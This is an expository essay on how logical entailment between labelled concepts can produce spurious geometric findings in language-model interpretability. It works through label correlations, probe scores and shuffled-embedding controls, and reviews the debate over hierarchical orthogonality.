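# Logical entailment between probed concepts as a confound in interpretability

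## How definitions force relations between measured concepts

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally, and in particular which internal quantities correspond to which human concepts. Researchers typically start with labelled examples, such as words marked "animal" or "not animal", and search the network's internal numbers for a pattern that matches the labels. Many then compare the patterns for several concepts. For example, they may report that the pattern for "mammal" points in roughly the same direction as the pattern for "animal", and take this as evidence about how the network organises information.

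Many of these concepts, however, are related by definition. Every mammal is an animal, the word "short" starts with S, and a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Labels that respect such definitions correlate with one another, and whatever a researcher estimates from the labels can inherit the correlation. The logic of the labels is then a confound, because it produces an association that someone might wrongly attribute to what the network learned.

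### Entailment, exclusion and negation

One concept entails another when everything under the first must, by definition, fall under the second. Mammal entails animal, so mammal is the child concept and animal the parent. The relation runs one way, since many animals are not mammals. Mammals are a subset of animals, so if a researcher labels a list of words correctly, the words with the child label are a subset of those with the parent label, which is called set inclusion. Entailments can chain together to form a hierarchy. Poodle entails dog, dog entails mammal, and mammal entails animal, so poodle entails animal.

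*An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) gives a full inventory of such relations. It classifies each pair of concepts by which of four regions are empty: things under both concepts, only the first, only the second, or neither. Excluding concepts that cover nothing or everything, there are seven relations. Two are entailment (crow and bird) and reverse entailment (European and French). Couch and sofa are equivalent. Human and nonhuman are negations, because everything is exactly one of the two. Cat and dog are mutually exclusive, which is a weaker relation because nothing is both but some things, such as teapots, are neither. Most antonyms are also mutually exclusive in this way, since something lukewarm is neither hot nor cold. Animal and nonhuman overlap and together cover everything. All remaining pairs, such as hungry and hippo, count as independent.

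These relations also combine to force others. Fish excludes human, and nonhuman is the negation of human, so fish entails nonhuman. A researcher who picks a few dozen concepts can therefore end up with forced relations between pairs they never considered. But some combinations don't force a relation: if two concepts each exclude a third, they may still be equivalent, nested, exclusive or independent.

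The hierarchy usually comes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning*, treated its parent and child links as close matches for entailment. They wrote that siblings, the concepts that share a direct parent, only "tend to exclude one another". In their example, dalmatian, pug and puppy all sit directly under dog, but a dalmatian can be a puppy, so anyone who relies on siblings being exclusive has to check the word lists.

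Interpretability papers differ in what they define hierarchy over. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) defines it over word lists. Under its definition, a concept is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines it over activity inside the network, so one feature is the child of another if the parent fires every time the child does. Two concepts can meet the first definition without meeting the second, because one word list can be a subset of the other even if the network has no internal feature for either concept.

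### Relations of fact and of word use

Philosophers call truths that hold by definition analytic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts the analytic sentence "Ophthalmologists are doctors", which anyone who knows the words can see is true, with the synthetic sentence "Ophthalmologists are rich", which depends on how ophthalmologists are paid. Two concepts can also be associated without either entailing the other. Someone may always think of bachelors as unharried, but a harried bachelor is not a contradiction. Such associations are common in text, where "dog" and "leash" turn up together.

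A researcher cannot distinguish these cases from labels alone. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which differ in meaning but perhaps apply to exactly the same creatures. A researcher who labelled a thousand species for both would get two identical columns, just as for "couch" and "sofa". Quine went on to doubt that the analytic/synthetic distinction is real, and philosophers still disagree about it.

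Labels for two concepts are correlated whenever their examples overlap, whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. A researcher who worries that a probe for "ophthalmologist" detects wealth can look for examples of poor ophthalmologists. If the worry is that the probe detects "doctor", there are no counterexamples to find, because an ophthalmologist is by definition a doctor. When the relation is definitional, one of the four combinations of labels is empty, and collecting more data can't fill it.

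### The measuring tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then transforms these lists. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and each list is a vector, or a point in a space of many dimensions. The model also stores fixed vectors for the tokens in its vocabulary, which researchers call embeddings on the input side and unembeddings on the output side. Gemma-2B, the model that Park and colleagues studied most closely, has 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding of 2,048 numbers.

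A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to these vectors. It multiplies each number in a vector z by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs "yes" if the total, v·z + b, is above zero. Researchers fit the weights v to labelled examples, usually with logistic regression.

A concept vector is a direction in the same space that stands for a concept. A probe's weights can serve as one. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, the difference of means, which averages the activations on texts that express the concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and scales the result to length one. Linear discriminant analysis adds a correction for spread. Park and colleagues' version multiplies the mean vector of the concept's words by the inverse of their covariance matrix, so that directions in which those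 words vary widely count for less. Researchers mostly compare two concept vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few parts. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of mostly zero values, f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec f + b_dec. Each entry of f is called a latent. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and a latent that fires adds its own decoder direction to the sum. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which grows with the amount of activity in f. Researchers name each latent afterwards by looking at when it fires. The penalty matters for entailed concepts because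 it is lower for one active latent than for two. Chanin and colleagues trace a failure they call feature absorption to this difference. In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire where a more specific one carries its direction.

In steering, the researcher intervenes on a running model by adding a multiple of a concept vector to its activations, then observes the output. If adding the "boiling water" vector makes the model write about boiling water, the vector has at least some causal connection with the concept.

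### A thousand words

A list of 1,000 words might include 250 that name animals, 50 of which name mammals. Fifty is also the smallest number of words that Park and colleagues accepted for a concept. The parent concept, animal, then has a share p_p = 0.25 of the list, and the child concept, mammal, has a share p_c = 0.05.

The correlation between two yes/no labels is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the share of words that carry both labels, minus the share that would carry both if the labels were unrelated, which is p_c × p_p. If "mammal" and "animal" were unrelated, about 12.5 words would have both. Because every mammal is an animal, all 50 do. So the covariance is p_c − p_c p_p, or p_c(1 − p_p), which is 0.0375. The standard deviations are √(p_c(1 − p_c)) and √(p_p(1 − p_p)), about 0.218 and 0.433. Dividing and simplifying gives

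correlation = √[ p_c(1 − p_p) / ( p_p(1 − p_c) ) ] ≈ 0.40.

The forced correlation depends only on the fractions of the list that are mammals and animals, not on any property of a network. Whoever made the list partly chose those fractions. With 200 mammals among the 250 animals, the correlation would be 0.87, and with only 5 it would be 0.12. Dropping 500 of the non-animals from the original list would lower it from 0.40 to 0.33.

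When one concept is the negation of another, every word carries exactly one of the two labels. If p is the share of words with the first label, the covariance is −p(1 − p) and the product of the standard deviations is p(1 − p), so the correlation is −1 whatever the sizes of the two groups. For mutually exclusive siblings, such as 50 mammals and 50 birds in a list of 1,000 words, the covariance is −0.05 × 0.05 = −0.0025. The product of the standard deviations is 0.0475, so the correlation is about −0.05.

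| Relation | Example | Words with both labels | Label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | all that have either | +1 |
| Entailment | 50 mammals, 250 animals | 50 | about +0.40 |
| Mutual exclusion | 50 mammals, 50 birds | 0 | about −0.05 |
| Negation | animal, non-animal | 0 | −1 |
| Logical independence | hungry, hippo | depends on the list | not fixed |

The correlation between siblings is easy to misread, because exclusion is as strict as entailment but barely affects the correlation when both concepts are small. Most words are neither mammals nor birds. Siblings are useful because their labels don't overlap, so if a study finds that the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are strongly similar, label overlap cannot be the cause.

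### A mammal probe that only knows animals

Entailment can also inflate the score of a single probe. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of true cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive classification is lowered. Equivalently, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random word that has the label than to a random word that lacks it, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on how rare the concept is.

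Now suppose that a researcher trains a probe for "mammal" that gives every animal a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. The probe cannot tell a mammal from any other animal, such as a dog from a trout. The list has 50 mammals and 950 non-mammals, which makes 47,500 pairs of a mammal and a non-mammal. In 37,500 of them, the non-mammal is not an animal, so the mammal scores higher. In the other 10,000, the non-mammal is a bird, a fish or some other animal, so the scores tie. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (37,500 + 5,000) / 47,500, or about 0.895, which many readers would take as good evidence that the network represents mammals. If the test includes only the 250 animals, every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5.

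Whether a test exposes this probe depends on the choice of negatives, so balancing the test set does not help if the negatives still come from the whole list. On 50 mammals and 50 randomly chosen non-mammals, the probe would on average answer 89.5 per cent of cases correctly.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, give a real example of the same kind in images, where the concepts are related by fact rather than by definition. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they then collected pictures without a horse that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures labelled as horses. Although the second probes were trained without any examples of their concepts, they reached an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 for the ordinary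 probes and 50 for guessing. The two probe vectors for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for sink and toilet. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures at random, the accuracy of their standard classifier probes fell from about 83 per cent to 55, apparently because those probes had mostly detected backgrounds such as pasture, road and sky.

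Their background test works because the same animal can appear against different backgrounds, such as a horse on a beach. The matching test for "mammal" and "animal" would need a mammal that is not an animal, which the definition of "mammal" rules out. The two concepts can only be separated using animals that are not mammals. A study that leaves these out of its negative examples cannot show whether its "mammal" probe detects mammals or animals in general.

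### What would appear without learning

Comparing a reported relation between two concepts with a logic-only baseline shows how much of that relation would appear even if the network had learned nothing about it. The baseline is the value that the measurement takes when the definitional relations between the labels are kept and all learned meaning is removed.

Suppose we give each of the thousand words a random vector, with no preferred direction, and compute difference-of-means vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Each concept vector is a weighted sum of the same 1,000 random vectors, with positive weights on the words inside the concept and negative weights on the words outside. The weights are the labels, shifted to average zero and rescaled. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so the products of different words' vectors roughly cancel, leaving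 only the match between the two sets of weights, which is the label correlation. The expected cosine between the concept vectors is therefore about 0.40, give or take about 0.02 in a space of 2,048 dimensions, even though the word vectors are noise.

Researchers can get the same kind of baseline from a real model with a shuffled control. Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the model's embeddings to words but kept the word lists. After the shuffle, "dog" may have the vector that belonged to "diamond", but the mammal list is still part of the animal list. They claim hierarchical orthogonality, meaning that the vector from a parent concept to its child is at right angles to the parent's own vector. Findings of this sort need to be compared with the shuffled control.

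Another control uses a network with random weights instead of a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects cases in which probes, SAEs and other methods produce plausible findings from networks with random weights. In its own small demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative of this kind. Random weights and shuffled embeddings control for different things, however. A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, and a probe may still be able to detect spelling or sentence length in it. Shuffling keeps the trained vectors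 but removes their correspondence to the words.

Zero is also an unsafe baseline when a measurement has structure of its own. Cowley and colleagues compared 18 words for states of water with numerical temperatures. They took differences between pairs of words within each group and tested whether the pattern of similarities among those differences agreed across the groups. The rank correlation was 0.62. When they shuffled the labels, it still averaged 0.31, half the original value, because two differences that share a word resemble each other however the words are matched. The finding still holds, since 95 per cent of the shuffles gave correlations below 0.41.

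A reported relation between concepts has at least five possible sources. One is the labels themselves, which can be related by set inclusion, negation or exclusion. Testing on held-out pairs does not necessarily remove the labels' influence, because a held-out relation may follow logically from relations in the training data. Bowman and colleagues demonstrated this with 80 random sets that had no meaning beyond their logical relations to one another. The better of their networks correctly labelled 98.1 per cent of the held-out statements that followed from the training statements.

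The estimation method may also produce the relation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how models explain themselves, shuffles the labels and refits to check whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. The probe's training data matters too. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which probes for the parent–child relation scored above 90 per cent when only the parent word was new to them, and below 60 per cent when both words were new.

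Text statistics could also be responsible, since a network trained to predict words will place words that occur in similar contexts near each other, whether or not one entails the other. For findings that rest on an SAE, the cause could be the SAE's training objective, because its sparsity penalty directly affects how concepts that always occur together are represented. The explanation most studies look for is learned meaning, where the network has learned that mammals are animals and its activations reflect this.

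Several of these can operate at once. A cosine of 0.60 between "mammal" and "animal" would exceed the 0.40 that the labels force, but the excess could still come from the contexts in which the words appear.

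## The case that models learn the geometry of hierarchy

Park and colleagues, who claimed hierarchical orthogonality, make the most fully developed argument that networks learn hierarchy. They started with a requirement for what a concept vector should do when added to a model's activations, and derived from it the angle that parent and child vectors should form. They then measured that angle in the language models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. An exact angle is a more demanding prediction than similarity between "mammal" and "animal", some of which follows from the labels anyway.

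### Choosing how to measure angles

The theory concerns the last step of a language model. The model turns a text x into a vector λ(x), and it stores an unembedding γ(y) for every token y. Stacked together, the unembeddings form the unembedding matrix. The score of a token, called its logit, is the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), summing over all tokens y′.

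For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is therefore λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that this formula leaves angles undetermined. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves every dot product, and therefore every probability, unchanged. But the unembeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which angle is right.

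They therefore used meaning to choose an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but a switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian are not. A causal inner product puts the vectors for any two causally separable concepts at right angles.

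To estimate it, they assumed that a word's value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one, if we draw the word at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They had no principle for choosing within the family and took the simplest member, which uses the inverse of the unembeddings' covariance matrix. In practice this means whitening the unembeddings:

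g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

After whitening, the vocabulary vectors have the same spread in every direction, and their ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the vectors for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as ten to do with verbs, formed blocks of higher similarity. The near-perpendicular pairs are weak evidence, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability. The blocks are stronger evidence, but some may have a simpler cause. The vectors from a verb to its "-ing" form and to its past tense can both subtract the same base verbs, which makes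 them similar whatever the model has learned.

Which geometry to use is still an open question. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural geometry for these representations is information geometry, which is based on how the model's output probabilities change.

### Why a concept needs a length

The theory of hierarchy defines one concept as subordinate to another when its tokens are a subset of the other's, without reference to meaning. A contrast between two concepts, such as dog versus cat, is subordinate to "animal" when the tokens for both concepts are in the animal set.

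Park and colleagues then require that adding a vector for "animal" to the context make an animal word more likely without affecting separable concepts, such as language, or subordinate ones. If the vector also made mammal words more likely relative to bird words, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

Their Theorem 4 follows from this requirement. "Cat" and "dog" are both animals, so the choice between them is subordinate to "animal", and adding the animal vector must not change their relative odds. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the animal vector with g(dog) − g(cat), which is zero only if "dog" and "cat" have the same projection onto the vector. By the same reasoning, all non-animals share a projection, which must be lower because adding the vector makes animals more likely. With a suitable choice of origin, every non-animal projects to 0 and every animal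 to the same positive number b. The paper predicts only approximate equality after training, with two clusters whose spread is small compared with b.

The number b sets the length of the concept vector. Without lengths, "mammal minus animal" has no definite meaning, because the direction of the difference depends on how long the two vectors are. Suppose the cosine between the animal and mammal directions is 0.6. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product of the difference with the animal vector is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the difference is not perpendicular to the animal vector. If the animal vector has length 3 and the mammal vector has length 5, the dot product is 3 × 5 × 0.6 − 9 = 0, so the difference is perpendicular to the animal vector.

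### The proof of the right angle

Theorem 8(a) states that the parent vector is perpendicular to the child vector minus the parent vector. The proof starts with the projections from Theorem 4. When a concept vector has length b, its dot product with each word in the concept is b². With the lengths of 3 and 5 from the example, there are three kinds of word:

| Word | Dot product with animal | Dot product with mammal | Dot product with mammal − animal |
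|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| trout | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference vector to a context therefore raises the logits of mammals, lowers those of other animals and leaves all other logits unchanged. So the difference vector represents the contrast between other animals and mammals. Both sides of that contrast are animals, which makes it subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal vector must not shift the odds between mammals and other animals. Any component of the animal vector along the difference vector would shift those odds, so the two vectors must be perpendicular.

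The last step depends on the causal inner product. Theorem 4 alone does not guarantee a right angle, since the three words can be placed so that all the dot products in the table hold while the two concept vectors meet at some other angle. The last step gets the right angle by assuming that the vector that steers a concept is also the direction in which the concept's words differ. The 2023 paper proved this for concepts with matched word pairs, such as king and queen. The 2025 proof extends it to contrasts without such pairs, where, for example, no particular mammal is the counterpart of "trout".

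The rest of Theorem 8 applies the same idea to contrasts and longer chains. The vector from mammal to bird is perpendicular to the animal vector and to the vector from plant to animal. The step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to dog, so each level of the hierarchy adds its own perpendicular component. The cosine between parent and child therefore equals the length of the parent vector divided by the length of the child vector, here 3/5.

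All of this holds only if such vectors exist. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect them. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, they proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to line up all the word differences that express one concept. It can also make independent concepts nearly perpendicular, even under the ordinary dot product. But for their full set of results, they assumed that every combination of concepts occurs in the training data. Concepts linked by entailment violate this assumption because one of their combinations never occurs.

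### Held-out words and siblings

Park and colleagues collected all the words in or below each WordNet category, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and dropped categories with too few words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They set the length of each category's vector to the average projection of its words.

To check that the vectors exist, they estimated each one from 70 per cent of a category's words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for members and 0 for other words. In most noun categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the embeddings, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0. Set inclusion cannot explain this result, because each test involves only one category, such as testing whether a vector estimated from some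 mammals picks out other mammals.

The spelling variants weaken the test somewhat, because "Dog" can be in the training part and "Dogs" in the test part, and the two probably have similar unembeddings for reasons unrelated to the category. Shuffling removes that similarity together with the meaning, so the shuffled control cannot detect the problem. Keeping all forms of a word in the same part would fix it.

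Sibling concepts provide separate evidence. If the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the animal vector, they should be similar. In Gemma, the cosines between concept vectors followed distances in the WordNet hierarchy. In the shuffled control, parents and children still had similar vectors, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. The similarity between siblings must therefore come from the trained embeddings. This similarity is weaker evidence for the perpendicular structure, because any model that places the words for living things near one another would produce it.

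The predicted right angle also appeared. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0 for noun and verb categories in Gemma and for noun categories in LLaMA-3-8B, the only ones reported for that model. Without the whitening step, it was not close to 0 in Gemma. Two results complicate the interpretation. Shuffled embeddings gave the same right angle when the authors used all the words, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports it for embeddings built only from word co-occurrence.

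### What the intervention adds

Park and colleagues also tested whether a parent vector has side effects on its children. They took the difference between two parent vectors, such as animal minus plant, scaled it to length one and added it to the context vector. They measured the change in log-odds for pairs of words, one from each side of a contrast, and reported the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.

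| Vector added | Change between the parents | Contrast inside one parent | Change inside that parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word barely change on average.

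The input text does not affect the result of this experiment. Before the intervention, the log-odds are ℓ(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), where ℓ(x) is the context vector in the whitened space. Afterwards they are (ℓ(x) + v)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). The change, as the authors note, is v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which does not depend on ℓ(x). One could therefore calculate the whole table from the unembedding matrix and the word lists, without running the model on any text.

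The table is therefore a second measurement of the same geometry. A mean near zero for mammals and reptiles shows that the plant-to-animal vector is nearly perpendicular to the average difference between reptile and mammal words, much as Theorem 8(c) predicts. The vectors were also estimated from all the words, including those in the test pairs. So the table cannot show that the network uses the hierarchy in its computation.

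It does show how large the effects are and how much they vary, which the cosines do not. The theory requires the parent vector to leave the odds within every child pair unchanged, not just the average. A standard deviation of 1.22 means the odds for an individual reptile and mammal often shift by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. Whitening gives the vocabulary a standard deviation of 1 along any unit vector, so the difference between two randomly drawn tokens has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The standard deviations for the child contrasts are 1.22, 1.54 and 1.14, which are close to that, so the parent vector shifts individual child pairs about as much as an arbitrary vector of the same length would shift random pairs.

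### Middle layers and other networks

An intervention in an earlier layer is more informative, because the rest of the network has to process the change before it reaches the output. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, intervened this way in four Llama and Qwen models. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only examples the model already answered correctly. From prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they estimated a linear map from the activations for "Osaka" to those for "Japan", and ran the map backwards to get a vector for each parent. They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

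In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the correct parent in 52 per cent of cases for research topics and 93 per cent for organisations, with the other domains in between. Subtracting the vector for the true parent and adding one for a different parent made the model favour the new parent in 35 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the domain. For example, the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan after the edit, but it still classed LeBron James as a basketball player rather than a tennis player.

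Sakata and colleagues compared their method with a standard linear classifier and with a parent vector made by averaging its children. They reported no shuffled control, but the averaging baseline is useful because set inclusion can create a relation between parent and child vectors through averaging over shared members. This baseline identified the correct parent in only 29 to 47 per cent of cases. However, many of the relations are facts, such as Osaka being in Japan, rather than entailments. For organisms, where the relations are closest to being true by definition, accuracy was 72 per cent and interventions succeeded 57 per cent of the time. These results show that a model's middle layers carry usable information about parents, but they do not test orthogonality.

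Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked outside the final layer for a right angle between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector. They studied 25 vision models and 19 language models, represented each concept by the average of its members, and whitened the activations. Averaged across layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine between parent and child was about 0.72, and the cosine between the parent and child-minus-parent vectors was about 0. The child-minus-parent vectors of siblings had an average cosine of −0.30 with one another. The values varied by layer, but the pattern held at every layer.

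These figures are partly redundant. If the right angle is exact, a cosine of 0.72 means only that the child vector is about 1.4 times as long as the parent vector. The −0.30 may arise because a parent's average includes its children's members. The children's deviations from that average would then tend to cancel, so they would have to point away from one another to some degree.

As a baseline, Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept. The cosine with the child fell to 0.00, and the cosine that had been near 0 became −0.71. But any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71 in this second comparison, so it adds no information to the first. Lee and colleagues call a similar comparison in the earlier work largely trivial.

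The study also used untrained networks, but only in a separate test of whether the step from one concept to another points the same way in two models after a rotation. The average cosine was 0.91 for pairs of trained language models and near zero for untrained networks. This agreement depends on training, but it isn't specific to hierarchy, because the test covers steps between any two concepts, such as cat and dog. The paper reports no shuffled control for the angles within a model.

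### Logic as something models encode

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, makes the broader claim that embeddings encode inclusion, intersection and union. The paper describes a concept by its attributes as well as its members. An attribute such as "can fly" corresponds to a direction and a threshold in embedding space, which separate objects that have the attribute from those that lack it. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. "Eagle" has every attribute of "bird" and some more, so its region lies inside that of "bird".

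To test whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong computes

inclusion = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), summing over attributes m.

Here π_A(m) is the average projection of A onto the direction for attribute m, σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) converts B's projection to a positive weight. The score is high when A has the attributes with the largest weights for B.

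The paper's main theorem is that these attributes always generate a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them both and a most specific one above them both. But every table of objects and attributes generates a lattice, including a table made from random embeddings, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from how well the lattice's order matches WordNet's.

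Xiong tested this on animals, plants, food, events and cognition, using attributes that GPT-4o had chosen and assigned to each object. The best F1 score, a measure that falls with both missed and false inclusions, was 77.1 for animals in LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 66.7 for a baseline that used simple averages and 47.3 for a random baseline. The method beat the simple averages in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain, and scored lower only for plants in Mistral-7B (57.1 against 60.5).

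The results for intersections are less convincing. For "dog" and "wolf", the top terms were "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which refers to a wolf. If the two concepts are mutually exclusive, their intersection should be empty, so the list looks more like a set of close neighbours. However, on 200 sampled pairs per domain that have a common descendant in WordNet, the method ranked the correct answer higher than both baselines.

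The paper reports no shuffled control for any of these tests. The control matters because the attribute table already contains much of the hierarchy. If GPT-4o gave "dog" nearly all the attributes of "mammal", directions estimated from that table could recover part of the order from the labels alone. Running the same procedure on shuffled embeddings would show how much of the 77.1 comes from the table.

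## The case that set inclusion produces the geometry

When Park and colleagues used all of each concept's words, shuffled embeddings gave the predicted right angle, just as Gemma's trained ones did. Shuffling removes the embeddings' meaning, so the angle alone cannot show that a model has learned a hierarchy.

Park and colleagues added the shuffled control after critics had produced much the same plots from nonsense categories. The critics attributed the result to whitening and the large number of dimensions. In an appendix, Park and colleagues attribute it more specifically to the parent category's words including the child's.

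### The same pictures from other word lists

One of the original figures projects all 256,000 of Gemma's tokens onto the plane containing the animal and mammal vectors. Mammal words appear in the upper right, and most of the vocabulary is near the origin.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), reran the original code with the same settings on different material. They first used ChatGPT to list words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Sadness was the child concept, and all the emotion words together were the parent. They expected joy words to project negatively onto the sadness vector, since joy and sadness are opposites, but these clustered around zero and the picture resembled the one for animals. They then made up five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin"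 and "jelly", and got a similar picture. The animal lists also gave a similar picture when they replaced Gemma's trained unembeddings with random ones.

They raised the same objection to a second claim in the paper, that sibling concepts such as mammal, bird and fish form a polytope, a shape with one concept at each corner. Nonsense categories formed polytopes too. This is unsurprising, because three points make a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in 2,048 dimensions a random vector almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a few others. Park, the paper's first author, replied on the forum LessWrong that the theory also predicts that the words of each category gather at their own corner, which they did in Gemma, with some scatter.

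The pictures are weak evidence for either side because they plot the same words that determined the axes. A commenter under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made this point, asking why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different. By a rough calculation, any list of 100 words would form a visible cluster even if the words had random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Each word makes up a hundredth of the list's average vector, which is enough to pull its own projection onto that average well above zero. On a scale where the average projects to 1, the listed words project to about 1 and all other words to about 0, both give or take 0.22.

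Held-out words do not have this advantage, so the nonsense plots undermine the pictures but leave Park and colleagues' test on held-out words standing.

Park also disputed the emotion plot. Its axes come from the sadness words and from all the emotion words, so the plot contains no joy vector. Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, and its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the sadness-minus-joy vector was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. The theory doesn't predict a right angle between those two vectors, because joy and sadness are siblings and should be somewhat similar.

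The critics also worried that if opposite concepts do not have opposite vectors in this geometry, subtracting the sadness vector will not make a model's output joyful. That is a fair warning to anyone who steers by flipping the sign of a single concept vector. But under Park and colleagues' definitions, the vector for moving from sadness to joy is the difference between the two concept vectors, and a researcher can add or subtract it to steer either way.

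### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha and colleagues explain their results with a made-up model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. They argue that whitening can put all six token vectors at right angles to one another, wherever they pointed before, because there are as many dimensions as tokens. They then sort the tokens into arbitrary categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

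These categories have nothing to do with the model's training, yet they satisfy Park and colleagues' Theorem 8, which states the right angles that a hierarchy should produce. Let every token vector have length 1. The lant vector is then a, and Park and colleagues' rule for lengths makes the blegg vector the average, (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and the dot product of blegg with itself is also 1/3, so blegg is exactly perpendicular to lant minus blegg. It is also perpendicular to lant minus nant, because its dot products with the two are equal. (The critics wrote the blegg vector as the plain sum a + b + c, which would give 1 − 3 = −2 for the parent–child case. The average repairs the example.)

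The example is slightly idealised because the real procedure subtracts the vocabulary's mean before whitening. The six token vectors then sum to zero, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and after whitening each pair has a cosine of −0.2. The theorem's dot products are still exactly zero, because that result requires only that all the token vectors have the same length and every pair has the same cosine.

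Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. For such models, the critics argue that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for n = 2,048. Made-up hierarchies should therefore satisfy the theorem up to errors of about 0.02. The critics conclude that a right angle is evidence of learning only if the measured cosines are clearly closer to zero than that.

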